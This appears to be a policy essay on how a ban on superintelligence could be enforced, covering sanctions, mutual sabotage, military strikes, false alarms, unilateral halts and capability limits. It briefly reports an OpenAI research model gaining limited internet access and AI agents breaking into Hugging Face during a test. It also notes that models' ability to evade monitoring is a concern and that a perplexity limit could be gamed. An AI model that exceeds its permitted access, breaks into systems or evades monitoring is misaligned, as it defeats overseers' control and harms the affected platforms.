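Sanctions hurt a country that cheats without making AI more dangerous. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, posted on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a country accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A council of 15 states can then order more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, so eight votes could condemn any of them.

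Under Gan's formula, if sanctions took another 1.0 from a cheat whom inspectors exposed in time, on top of what it lost in the open race, the shortest workable window would fall from 6.9 months to 4.4, and cooperation could last until about month 31. If the rival wouldn't race, sanctions would be the only punishment. With a 32% chance of discovery, they would have to take at least 2.2 from the cheat, which is more than the whole gain from cooperating.

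Sanctions that severe are plausible against a country that depends on imported chips, but much less so against the United States or China, whose trading partners would suffer too. Sanctions also work slowly. North Korea has enlarged its nuclear arsenal under UN sanctions since 2006, while governments might have only a few months to respond to a violation of an AI ban.

A country could make its own punishment for cheating more certain by handing over something valuable in advance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes ways the United States could prove that it would not use advanced AI to attack others. In one, a third party holds American assets in escrow, and the United States forfeits them if it breaks its promise. In another, an American first strike automatically triggers the destruction or locking of important American assets. A ban could use the escrow idea, so that no frightened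 rival would have to decide whether to punish. But the paper calls these mechanisms speculative and says the United States is very unlikely to accept them today. An automatic penalty would also punish an innocent country if the evidence was wrong.

Making a successful breakout less valuable would also weaken the temptation to cheat. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want countries to become resilient enough that nobody expects an overwhelming advantage from being first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, similarly prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. In Gan's baseline, lowering the value of a breakout from 3.2 to 2.8 would halve the monitoring that deterrence needs. Resilience could work against a rival with somewhat better AI, but Scher and colleagues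 doubt it would work against superintelligence, because they expect at least one new technology that is both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

### Sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rivals deter each other by threatening to disable any project that seems about to give its owner dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The responses escalate from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to possible strikes on data centres. They want governments to agree on these steps in advance so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a larger war.

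Fear of superintelligence makes a government's threat to race less believable, but it makes a threat to sabotage a rival's project more believable, because the government has a strong reason to carry it out. *The Closing Window* makes the general point that leaders worried enough to stop their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce a ban on others.

But leaders may fear war as well. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would succeed as reliably as a nuclear strike, since a country can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. And they see no moment to act as clear as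 a missile launch, because a country can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which seems worth a war.

A reply in the comments on their article defends the proposal by suggesting a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. It argues that such a project would probably run for months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. That may be true of a large, known data centre, but the argument is weaker for a project that nobody has found or that needs only a few chips.

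A ban would give MAIM the agreed line it most lacks. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, any larger training run would break it, whatever the run might have led to. A ban would also make sabotage look less like aggression. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* reports that the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". It argues in response that sabotage is self-defence against a coercive bid for total dominance. Countries that had signed a treaty allowing sabotage would have less ground to object to it, though they might still do so if they were the target.

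However, MAIM is mainly a threat against big projects that rivals can already see, and a ban would drive the remaining ones into hiding. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the key assumption that others can observe progress and interrupt it before anyone builds smarter-than-human AI. Once a project has finished training a model and copied the weights to other sites, destroying the original data centre doesn't undo the work.

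### Military force

The draft treaty on the book's website goes further than sabotage. Article XII lets any member seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military action if there is "credible evidence" that someone is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. Members should try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, except in an emergency. They must act proportionately, limit harm to civilians, publish their reasons and stop once the threat has gone. They may not take territory or overthrow a government.

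The draft also tries to prevent countries from escaping its limits by withdrawing, as North Korea did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before a country leaves, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it works on superintelligence after leaving, it can still be attacked, and the same applies to countries that never joined.

The weakest provision is a promise by all members not to retaliate for a measured strike. A country under attack would either have just broken the treaty or consider itself innocent, and it seems unlikely to keep that promise in either case. The draft justifies early strikes as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Many lawyers would dispute that, because the article refers to cases where an armed attack occurs.

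Nuclear history suggests that governments use force against weak states but hesitate to use it against strong ones. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then put much more effort into a secret programme. In 1964 President Johnson's government considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test but decided against it. A threat of force might therefore deter a small country from hosting a secret AI project but not stop the United States or China from running one.

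A war to enforce the ban could also destroy it. *The Closing Window* warns that a long conflict between the two powers could rule out cooperation on AI and push both to develop it faster as a weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that threats of sabotage raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but an unrestrained race raises it too, and they say they can't tell which is worse. One of their worries is that someone in the chain of command won't know the rules.

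### Acting on a false alarm

In Gan's model, inspectors never accuse an innocent country. Real inspectors would, and the rarer secret projects are, the larger the share of alarms that would be false. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival has a secret project. Over a year, monitoring has a 32% chance of exposing a real project, and a 3% chance of producing a convincing false alarm if there is none. Out of 1,000 such cases, there would be 16 true alarms and about 28 false ones, so after an alarm there would be only a 36% chance that the rival was guilty. If inspectors could cut the false alarm rate to 0.5%, that chance would rise to 77%.

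The chance that an alarm is correct affects how much risk of war a strike could justify. Suppose that chance is 36%, a secret project left alone has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, and a strike has a 50% chance of stopping it. A strike after an alarm then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.36 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3.6 percentage points. If the strike has more than a 3.6% chance of starting an equally terrible war, it adds more risk than it removes. Someone who believes that any superintelligence would kill everyone might replace the 20% with 100%, and would then accept a risk of war of up to 18%. Two allies with the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether to attack.

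The book's draft would have the council review a strike only afterwards. If the council found the strike unnecessary, it could call for sanctions on the attacker, but these would do little for the country that had lost its data centres.

Inspecting the site before a strike would help much more. Under the draft, a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, once a majority of the council has approved the visit. If they confirmed a forbidden project, the acceptable risk of war in the first example would rise from 3.6% to 10%, and if they found nothing, there would be no strike. A day's delay matters little when the response window is several months. It would be harder to decide what to do if the country refused to let inspectors in, because refusal is evidence of guilt but not proof, as the United States found out in Iraq.

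## What happens if only some countries stop?

Countries that never agreed to a ban could keep developing AI without breaking it. The Sanders-Casar bill would apply only within the reach of American law, and Marcus called a permanent, unilateral ban "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that China would not stop developing advanced AI if the United States did. He expected the bill to give China a strategic advantage without addressing the underlying risks. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, Pethokoukis (2026) asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful AI in late 2022 instead of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT.

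Castro's second point ought to worry supporters of a ban more than the first. If superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, American restraint helps only if it also delays or prevents superintelligence elsewhere.

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, say the ban would not remain purely American, because their plan also calls for international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Sanders has also urged Trump to work with Xi on a ban, according to Roll Call. But the domestic ban would start at once, and the agreements might take years or never happen.

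Many people who want superintelligence banned also worry that countries outside a ban would keep developing AI. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* opposes a ban on new data centres in the United States alone and calls for an international system of verification. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a halt by the leading country alone would probably not be enough, because the country in second place would catch up and then carry on.

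Marcus prefers a rule proposed by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, under which companies could build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority that they could control them. Such a rule could end the halt without another act of Congress. Until someone provided that proof, though, it would restrict American companies but not Chinese ones, just as the bill would.

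### How long a lead lasts

A leader that stops does not lose its lead straight away. In Gan's model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower advances in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at speed a. Diffusion, the spread of methods and knowledge from the leader, closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap G each month. The follower's total speed is a + δG, so if the leader stops, the follower catches up after

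T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

Suppose the gap is six units and the follower initially advances by one unit a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from copying the leader. At that speed it would catch up in six months, but copying slows as the follower has less left to copy. Halfway there, copying adds only 0.4 units a month, and near the end the follower relies almost entirely on its own research. The formula gives a catch-up time of 12 months, with just under four for the first half of the gap and just over eight for the second.

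The result depends on how far behind the follower is and on how much of its progress comes from diffusion when the leader stops. If that share is d, and the follower was keeping pace until then, the formula becomes

T = lag × ln(1/(1 − d)) / d.

| Share of progress from diffusion | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 4 months | 8 months | 17 months |
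| 80% | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 90% | 8 months | 15 months | 31 months |

In Gan's main case, which also lets research speed up over time, the follower is six months behind, needs 12 months to catch up and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion. Gan calculated the 81% from the other two figures, which the AI Futures Project had offered as judgements in a worked example, so it isn't evidence that a leader has 12 months. In the simpler formula, a 12-month catch-up time would imply a diffusion share of 94% if the lag were four months and 58% if it were eight. The growth of compute and its effect on the speed of research are also assumptions.

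Export controls would slow the follower's own research, so it would take longer to catch up. In the example with six units, halving that research increases the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16 and a half. Halving diffusion instead, perhaps by making it harder for Chinese companies to distil American models, has the same effect, and doing both increases it to 24 months. These delays are worthwhile but small for a ban that might have to last for decades. As long as the follower does any research of its own, a leader that stops for good will eventually fall behind, so Marcus is right about a ban that is both permanent and unilateral.

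A leader that slows down can do much better than one that stops. If the leader in the example still advances by 0.2 units a month, a fifth of the follower's initial speed, the follower can never overtake it, because the follower can advance no faster than that without copying. In Gan's full model, the leader keeps its lead if it spends about 0.9% of its compute on making AI more capable, compared with 50% at full speed. If it spends only 0.5%, the follower can overtake it after about 20 months.

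That is a surprisingly small effort, and it depends on the assumption that the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. If the figure were 50%, the leader would have to spend 12.5% of its compute. Slowing down also uses up some of the lead, leaving the leader less time to respond if it later had to stop completely.

Gan's simulations also count against Castro's claim that stopping alone would not reduce the danger. In them, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80% when both countries race. It falls to 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27% if both pause. Pausing alone works nearly as well because the leader restarts with more safety knowledge and still finishes first.

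But these figures describe a scenario in which AI is very dangerous, and they hold only if the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI for defence. If the second country can still cause a catastrophe after the first has finished, even a 24-month pause by both leaves the risk at 79%. The benefit of pausing alone also depends on restarting in time, which a permanent ban would forbid. Congress could repeal the ban, but it would have to notice the danger and pass a law, and companies would have to rebuild their teams, before the follower caught up.

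### How far behind is China?

American officials describe the US lead over China as large. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said China was "trailing substantially" in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), and Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was ahead "by a lot". Researchers usually estimate the gap in months. China's best models lag by "several months or more", according to Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China*, and Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. Aaron Scher of MIRI said in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that a plan to race ahead of China would gain only "a couple months" for working out how to build AI safely.

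If the lag is about six months, Gan's formula gives the United States between six and 15 months, depending on how much China relies on diffusion. Most comparisons cover only publicly available models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones they have not released. The true gap may therefore be larger, though Chinese companies could also be holding models back.

*America First*, a 2026 Substack post, points out that people often say both that China will overtake the United States if America slows down and that Chinese companies make progress by copying American models. If the second claim is true, slowing American models might slow Chinese ones too, without a treaty. In Gan's main case, where diffusion provides four-fifths of the follower's progress, a halt by the leader would slow the follower greatly but not stop it.

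The post describes its argument as speculation and draws most of its evidence from social media. It also acknowledges that Chinese teams pioneered several techniques that American companies now use, and that their models trail American ones by only months even though the teams have less compute. Measuring how much of a new Chinese model's ability comes from the output of American models would help test the argument, but Chinese companies have good reason to keep that information to themselves.

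People also disagree about whether China is trying to win the same race. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers want to use AI in industry and public services and are not aiming for AGI. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy of putting AI into robots, drones and missile systems, so that China could win even if its models were one or two years behind. On CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin called the belief that China won't slow down if the United States does "complete BS".

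An American halt would be less risky if China were not rushing to build superintelligence first. But a government's present strategy is a weak basis for a permanent law. China might become more interested in superintelligence if it saw a chance to get there first, and some Chinese companies are already interested. In September 2025, Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, called superintelligence the ultimate goal.

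### Where the work went before

Two studies measured what happened when one country restricted a technology that remained available elsewhere. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private money. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used citations to track how scientists in the United States and abroad built on earlier discoveries before and after the policy, and compared stem-cell research with research the policy did not affect.

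American output of research on these cells fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and then research recovered. Scientists at elite American universities and those with foreign partners drove the recovery. The elite universities presumably found it easier to raise money from other sources.

So even a mild restriction considerably reduced research in the United States at first, and scientists then found ways around it, some of them through other countries. A criminal ban on frontier AI would be much harder to work around at home, since private funding could not make the work legal. It would also give researchers a stronger reason to leave. The study provides little evidence of how much they would achieve elsewhere, because a stem-cell laboratory needs nothing as scarce as ten thousand AI chips.

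The other study is about a ban on using AI, not on developing it. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, collected data on the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with programmers in other European countries before and after the ban.

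The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location, showed a significant rise in the use of tools to get round the block. The size of the fall is uncertain. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks.

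People could get round Italy's block in a few minutes with cheap software, but nobody can train a frontier model that way, so the Italian case is more relevant to what customers would do under an American ban. If Chinese companies offered better models than American companies could legally build, Americans would probably find ways to use them, and their payments would help fund the next Chinese models. Congress could forbid the imports, but it would have as much trouble as Italy did keeping people off foreign websites.

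### Countries outside a treaty

An agreement between the United States and China would deal with the most likely rival, but other countries could still refuse to join. The MIRI Technical Governance Team acknowledges that one reckless project outside its proposed treaty could undo everyone else's restraint. It also expects non-members to cause trouble even if they don't build superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them, a member might move secret work to their territory, and companies in non-member countries could undercut competitors that had to obey the rules. Those competitors would then lobby their own governments to stay out of the treaty.

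MIRI's main answer is to control the chips. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would include nearly every company that can make advanced AI chips or the equipment to produce them. Outsiders would have only the chips they already owned, which would eventually wear out. For this to work, countries that own many chips have to join at the start. MIRI would offer members access to shared computing clusters for beneficial uses, with financial help for poorer countries, and would threaten outsiders with trade restrictions and bans on their AI services. If outsiders worked towards superintelligence anyway, members could resort to sabotage or force.

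This argument is fairly convincing for a country with few chips. The United States could not do the same to China if it stopped alone, because China designs and makes its own AI chips, though not yet the best ones. A coalition that already included both could put great pressure on almost any other country, so it matters which countries stop first.

The coalition's main weakness is that better algorithms developed outside it might eventually make up for the lack of chips. MIRI recognises this, but expects it to take a country with little compute many years. A month after publishing that view, the MIRI Technical Governance Team released its estimate that algorithmic progress may be as fast as 60-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a hundredth of the compute it needed would have enough after little more than a year. It would take two years at tenfold a year and about four at threefold.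 But these rates reflect the work of researchers worldwide. If most of them stopped and progress slowed to a tenth of its present speed, the country would need about 11 years even on the fastest estimate.

### Researchers who leave

A ban would also put some of the world's most sought-after scientists out of their current jobs. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that few people can advance frontier AI, so a country outside the treaty would gain a great deal if even a handful moved there. By Gan's formula, if new recruits doubled the follower's own research in the six-unit example, its catch-up time after an American halt would fall from 12 months to about eight.

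If America banned AI development, many of the researchers who left would most likely go to China. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Most had chosen to work in America when their work was legal there, and a ban would remove one of their main reasons for staying.

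MIRI would extend the treaty's research restrictions to member countries' citizens and companies wherever they went. Those who funded, taught, hosted or equipped forbidden research would risk arrest. Governments would discourage experts from travelling to hostile states and pay for them to move into safer research. The offer of new jobs may matter more than the threat of arrest. A researcher who has settled in a country outside the treaty is hard to arrest, but few people would choose exile if they had interesting work at home.

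A treaty that included both the United States and China would do more than an American ban alone, because it would leave researchers with nowhere attractive to go. Under an American ban, an expert could join a large Chinese company with plenty of chips and colleagues. Under the treaty, the expert could still move to a small country that had not signed, but would find few chips or colleagues there.

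### What governments and companies have done so far

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in the autumn of 2026. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account of the meeting, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no mention of this in the written statements.

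The incident channel could help prevent a false alarm from becoming a crisis, and the dialogue gives officials a place to discuss verification if their leaders ever want it. Neither limits what anyone may build. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had asked for more in September, calling for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

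China would have its own reason to object to a deal, since a freeze would preserve the American lead for as long as it lasted. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to stay in second place permanently. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions that would slow Chinese AI, to get China to accept limits on both countries. Hal Brands, who writes on foreign policy for the American Enterprise Institute, is also open to a slower pace if China reciprocates (*The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, 2026). If the United States had already banned its own AI development, it would have less to offer in such a negotiation, because China would be getting American restraint without giving anything in return.

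Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace. By September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development, but wanted their competitors to slow down too. Anthropic said it would support a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist also wrote in favour of coordination, according to the Center for American Progress.

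A national ban would let American AI companies stop without losing ground to each other. Each company's closest competitors are mostly other American companies, only weeks or months behind, and the law would stop them all on the same day, so only foreign developers would gain.

OpenAI has stopped some of its work on its own. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The work resumed once the company had tightened its controls. Eleven days is about a sixteenth of a six-month lead, so the halt is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop alone for a year.

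## Would rules that permit and steer development leave less reason to cheat?

The simplest alternative to a ban is to forbid nothing and subsidise safer AI, as McGinnis proposed. Developers who turn down the money break no rule, so they have nothing to cheat on, but the subsidy also does not restrain reckless developers. It protects people only if the safer AI arrives first and can contain other AI. Other alternatives let development continue but attach conditions, and stricter conditions give developers more reason to break them.

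### Reports, audits and licences

California, New York and Illinois make the largest developers report on their work without limiting what they may build. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028.

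Companies have little reason to break these laws because obeying them is cheap. A company might still hide an embarrassing incident, and the penalty would hardly deter it. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic spent on computing about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But hiding an incident would bring the company no closer to superintelligence. The laws are useful against cheating mainly because auditors and officials learn how frontier developers work, which they would need to know to enforce anything stricter.

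Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, goes further and calls for licences that a company could get only by guaranteeing that a system is "controllable and safe", first before developing it and again before releasing it. This is close to the rule that Marcus prefers to the Sanders-Casar bill. Aguirre would also halt recursive self-improvement, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, and bar companies from a country's market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. Barring companies from a market could put pressure on a foreign company whose own government had signed no agreement, but not on a military project without customers.

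The temptation to break a licensing rule depends on how hard it is to pass the test for a licence. If a careful company could pass within a few months, it would gain little by going ahead without one. If nobody could pass, the rule would amount to a ban and be just as tempting to break.

### Limits on how capable a model may be

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They argue for continuing to build smarter AI within those limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

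Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better. The exponent is called the loss, and people often use the two terms interchangeably.

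Compute thresholds let through more capable models every year as methods improve, a weakness that a limit on perplexity would avoid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from METR that perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A developer can also monitor the loss during a training run and stop at the limit.

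But perplexity describes a model only after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, so it misses what reinforcement learning adds later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the proposal on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, the limit would be easy to game, and it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries greater alignment risks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model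 first. He would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

A company could break a perplexity limit without hiding any chips, by making its model's score look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary English would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Some changes to training methods would also leave honest experts unsure whether anyone had cheated. Larsen and his co-authors still support the proposal because they expect auditors to notice the worst abuses and improve the rule over time.

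No such rules exist yet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers are not left behind, and says its own pause in September hurt its competitive position.

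Amodei has also called for a speed limit, and Anthropic has adopted a small one. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. It has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. A company can easily keep promises this modest, partly because they reduce its lead so little.

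A stricter rule could limit how much compute a company spends on making AI more capable. Companies could use the rest for safety research and serving customers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, since a loophole would do more damage than an occasional false positive. In Gan's model, a leader can stay ahead while spending less than 1% of its compute on capabilities, so it could accept a very strict limit without losing its lead. But a company that decided to break the rule could move its chips back to capabilities work very quickly.

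### Plan A

The most detailed plan for steering development is Plan A, set out in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). It is a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

The deal makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, after which they advance together slowly. The countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", which relies on their ability to destroy one another's computing capacity. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that Plan A would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions, in which AI systems do the research and quickly build much better systems.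 Plan A therefore includes a ban too, though a narrower one than the MIRI draft's.

Countries would decide what else to forbid after seeing one another's work. Under the radical openness that Cotra (2026) describes in *Total research transparency would be nice*, anyone could, roughly speaking, see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. Data centres that only serve customers would stay private.

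This would remove one of the main obstacles Coe and Vaynman identified. A country that has already published its AI research risks much less by letting inspectors see it. It would still have reason to protect military work and private data, but the plan could keep these out of the public training centres. Openness would also make it harder for one company to get far ahead with a secret method, because everyone else would know the best published ones.

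The same openness would help a hidden project. Under Plan A, a secret team could read about new methods that it would have to invent for itself under the MIRI draft. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that other countries in the scenario behave naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they have an incentive to. If China hid 1% of its chips, it would have about 20,000 H100-equivalents for a secret project, based on Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, these could perform 10^26 FLOP in about five months, and the project could start with published methods.

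A secret project would still face lawful competitors that use the same methods and have about 100 times as many chips in China alone. Plan A therefore makes it easier to build a good model in secret but much harder to get ahead by doing so.

### Why milder rules are easier to keep

Political scientists have long noticed that countries keep most of their treaties, even though few provide for serious punishment. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that this is weak evidence of how countries would treat a demanding agreement, because governments mostly sign treaties that require only modest changes from what they would have done anyway. They call an agreement deep if it makes countries behave very differently, and argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because a country can gain more by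 breaking them.

A simple example illustrates the logic. Suppose two countries choose how fast to develop AI. A country that develops at speed x while its rival develops at speed y gets

x − x²/2 − y.

The first two terms are the country's own benefit, which grows more slowly as it approaches full speed, and the last is the harm from its rival's speed. Without an agreement, each country chooses a speed of 1. If both slow down by d, each gains d − d²/2 compared with the open race. A country that secretly returns to full speed gains another d²/2. If both countries return to the open race when cheating is discovered, inspectors need at least a d/2 chance of catching it to deter it.

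| Cut in speed | Each country's gain if both comply | Extra gain from cheating | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.125 | 25% |
| 100% (a complete halt) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

Halving the speed of development brings three-quarters of the gain from a complete halt, but only a quarter of the temptation to cheat. A country that slows slightly from its preferred speed gives up little, so it has little to recover by cheating. Each further cut makes it give up more than the last.

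The benefits and dangers of AI may not change so smoothly with the pace of development. If the first developer to finish takes everything, even a small increase in speed could decide the race, and a mild limit would be very tempting to break. And if any superintelligence would kill everyone, halving the speed of the race would only delay the disaster. The argument from depth works best when the benefits of AI come gradually and the danger falls steadily as development slows.

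Permitting development also reduces how far a cheat can get ahead of its rivals. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a cheat that went unnoticed for six months gained only three months' work, because its rival was lawfully working at half speed. Under a ban, the rival would be stopped and the cheat would gain six months' work. A small secret project would also keep falling behind lawful projects if development were permitted, while under a ban it could eventually pass everyone.

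Government money for safety research could strengthen this effect. If better safety methods let companies move at three-quarters of the top speed without adding to the danger, the cheat's gain would fall to six weeks' work. McGinnis's subsidy might therefore be more useful alongside a limit than in place of one.

Researchers would also have less reason to hide or move abroad under a licensing regime, because they could keep their jobs and publish their results. A secret project would have to compete with legal employers for staff. Inspectors could consult people still building frontier models, who would understand what a given number of chips might achieve. But licensing would also let a cheat keep copying the advances of licensed developers. In Gan's main case, a follower gets four-fifths of its progress from copying the leader, and it would lose most of that help under a ban.

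### Closer to the danger

A smaller lead over rivals reassures a government that mainly fears losing a race, but one that fears losing control of AI cares more about how long a cheat would need to reach a dangerous level. A cheat would need longer under a ban. Suppose that level is 24 months away at top speed, and that a large company breaks the rules and moves at top speed from whatever point the law has let it reach.

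| When the company breaks the rules | Time to the dangerous level after a complete halt | After lawful development at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 24 months | 24 months |
| After one year | 24 months | 18 months |
| After two years | 24 months | 12 months |
| After three years | 24 months | 6 months |

The half-speed developers would reach the danger after four years even if nobody cheated, unless the rules stopped them first. The middle column is too favourable to a ban, because chips and methods would still improve somewhat during a halt. But a lawful industry would keep large teams and working training systems, so it could break out much faster than one that had closed its laboratories.

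A capability limit can also leave developers with a stock of unused methods, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If companies have to stop at a certain perplexity but may continue their research, they have good reason to keep finding better methods to use when the limit rises. At the older estimate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold in two years. A company that then broke the limit could apply the full ninefold gain in efficiency to its next model. If a research ban had slowed progress to a tenth of its earlier rate, the gain over the same two years would be only about 1.25-fold.

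Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI creates an overhang. The MIRI draft creates a hardware overhang by letting monitored factories keep making chips. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that nobody need use up the overhang if the limit stays in place or rises gradually. They would much prefer the perplexity limit to come with restrictions on pretraining research, which would bring it closer to the MIRI draft.

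Each time the limit rose, companies might also race to release the first model at the higher level, and a company that had prepared in advance would have an advantage. The authority could reduce this pressure by raising the limit for everyone on a fixed date, but it would then have to stop every company if one company's tests revealed a problem.

A developer could also obey every rule and still build a system that people can't control, because nobody knows which increase in capability would first produce one. If each permitted step carried an independent 2% chance of doing so, ten steps would carry an 18% chance. If five companies each took ten different steps, the chance would rise to 64%. The 2% is only an assumption, and even if it were right, 64% would probably be too high, because the risks would overlap if the companies used similar methods. Licensing only finished products would not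 have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the agents responsible broke in during a test run by OpenAI, before any decision to release them.

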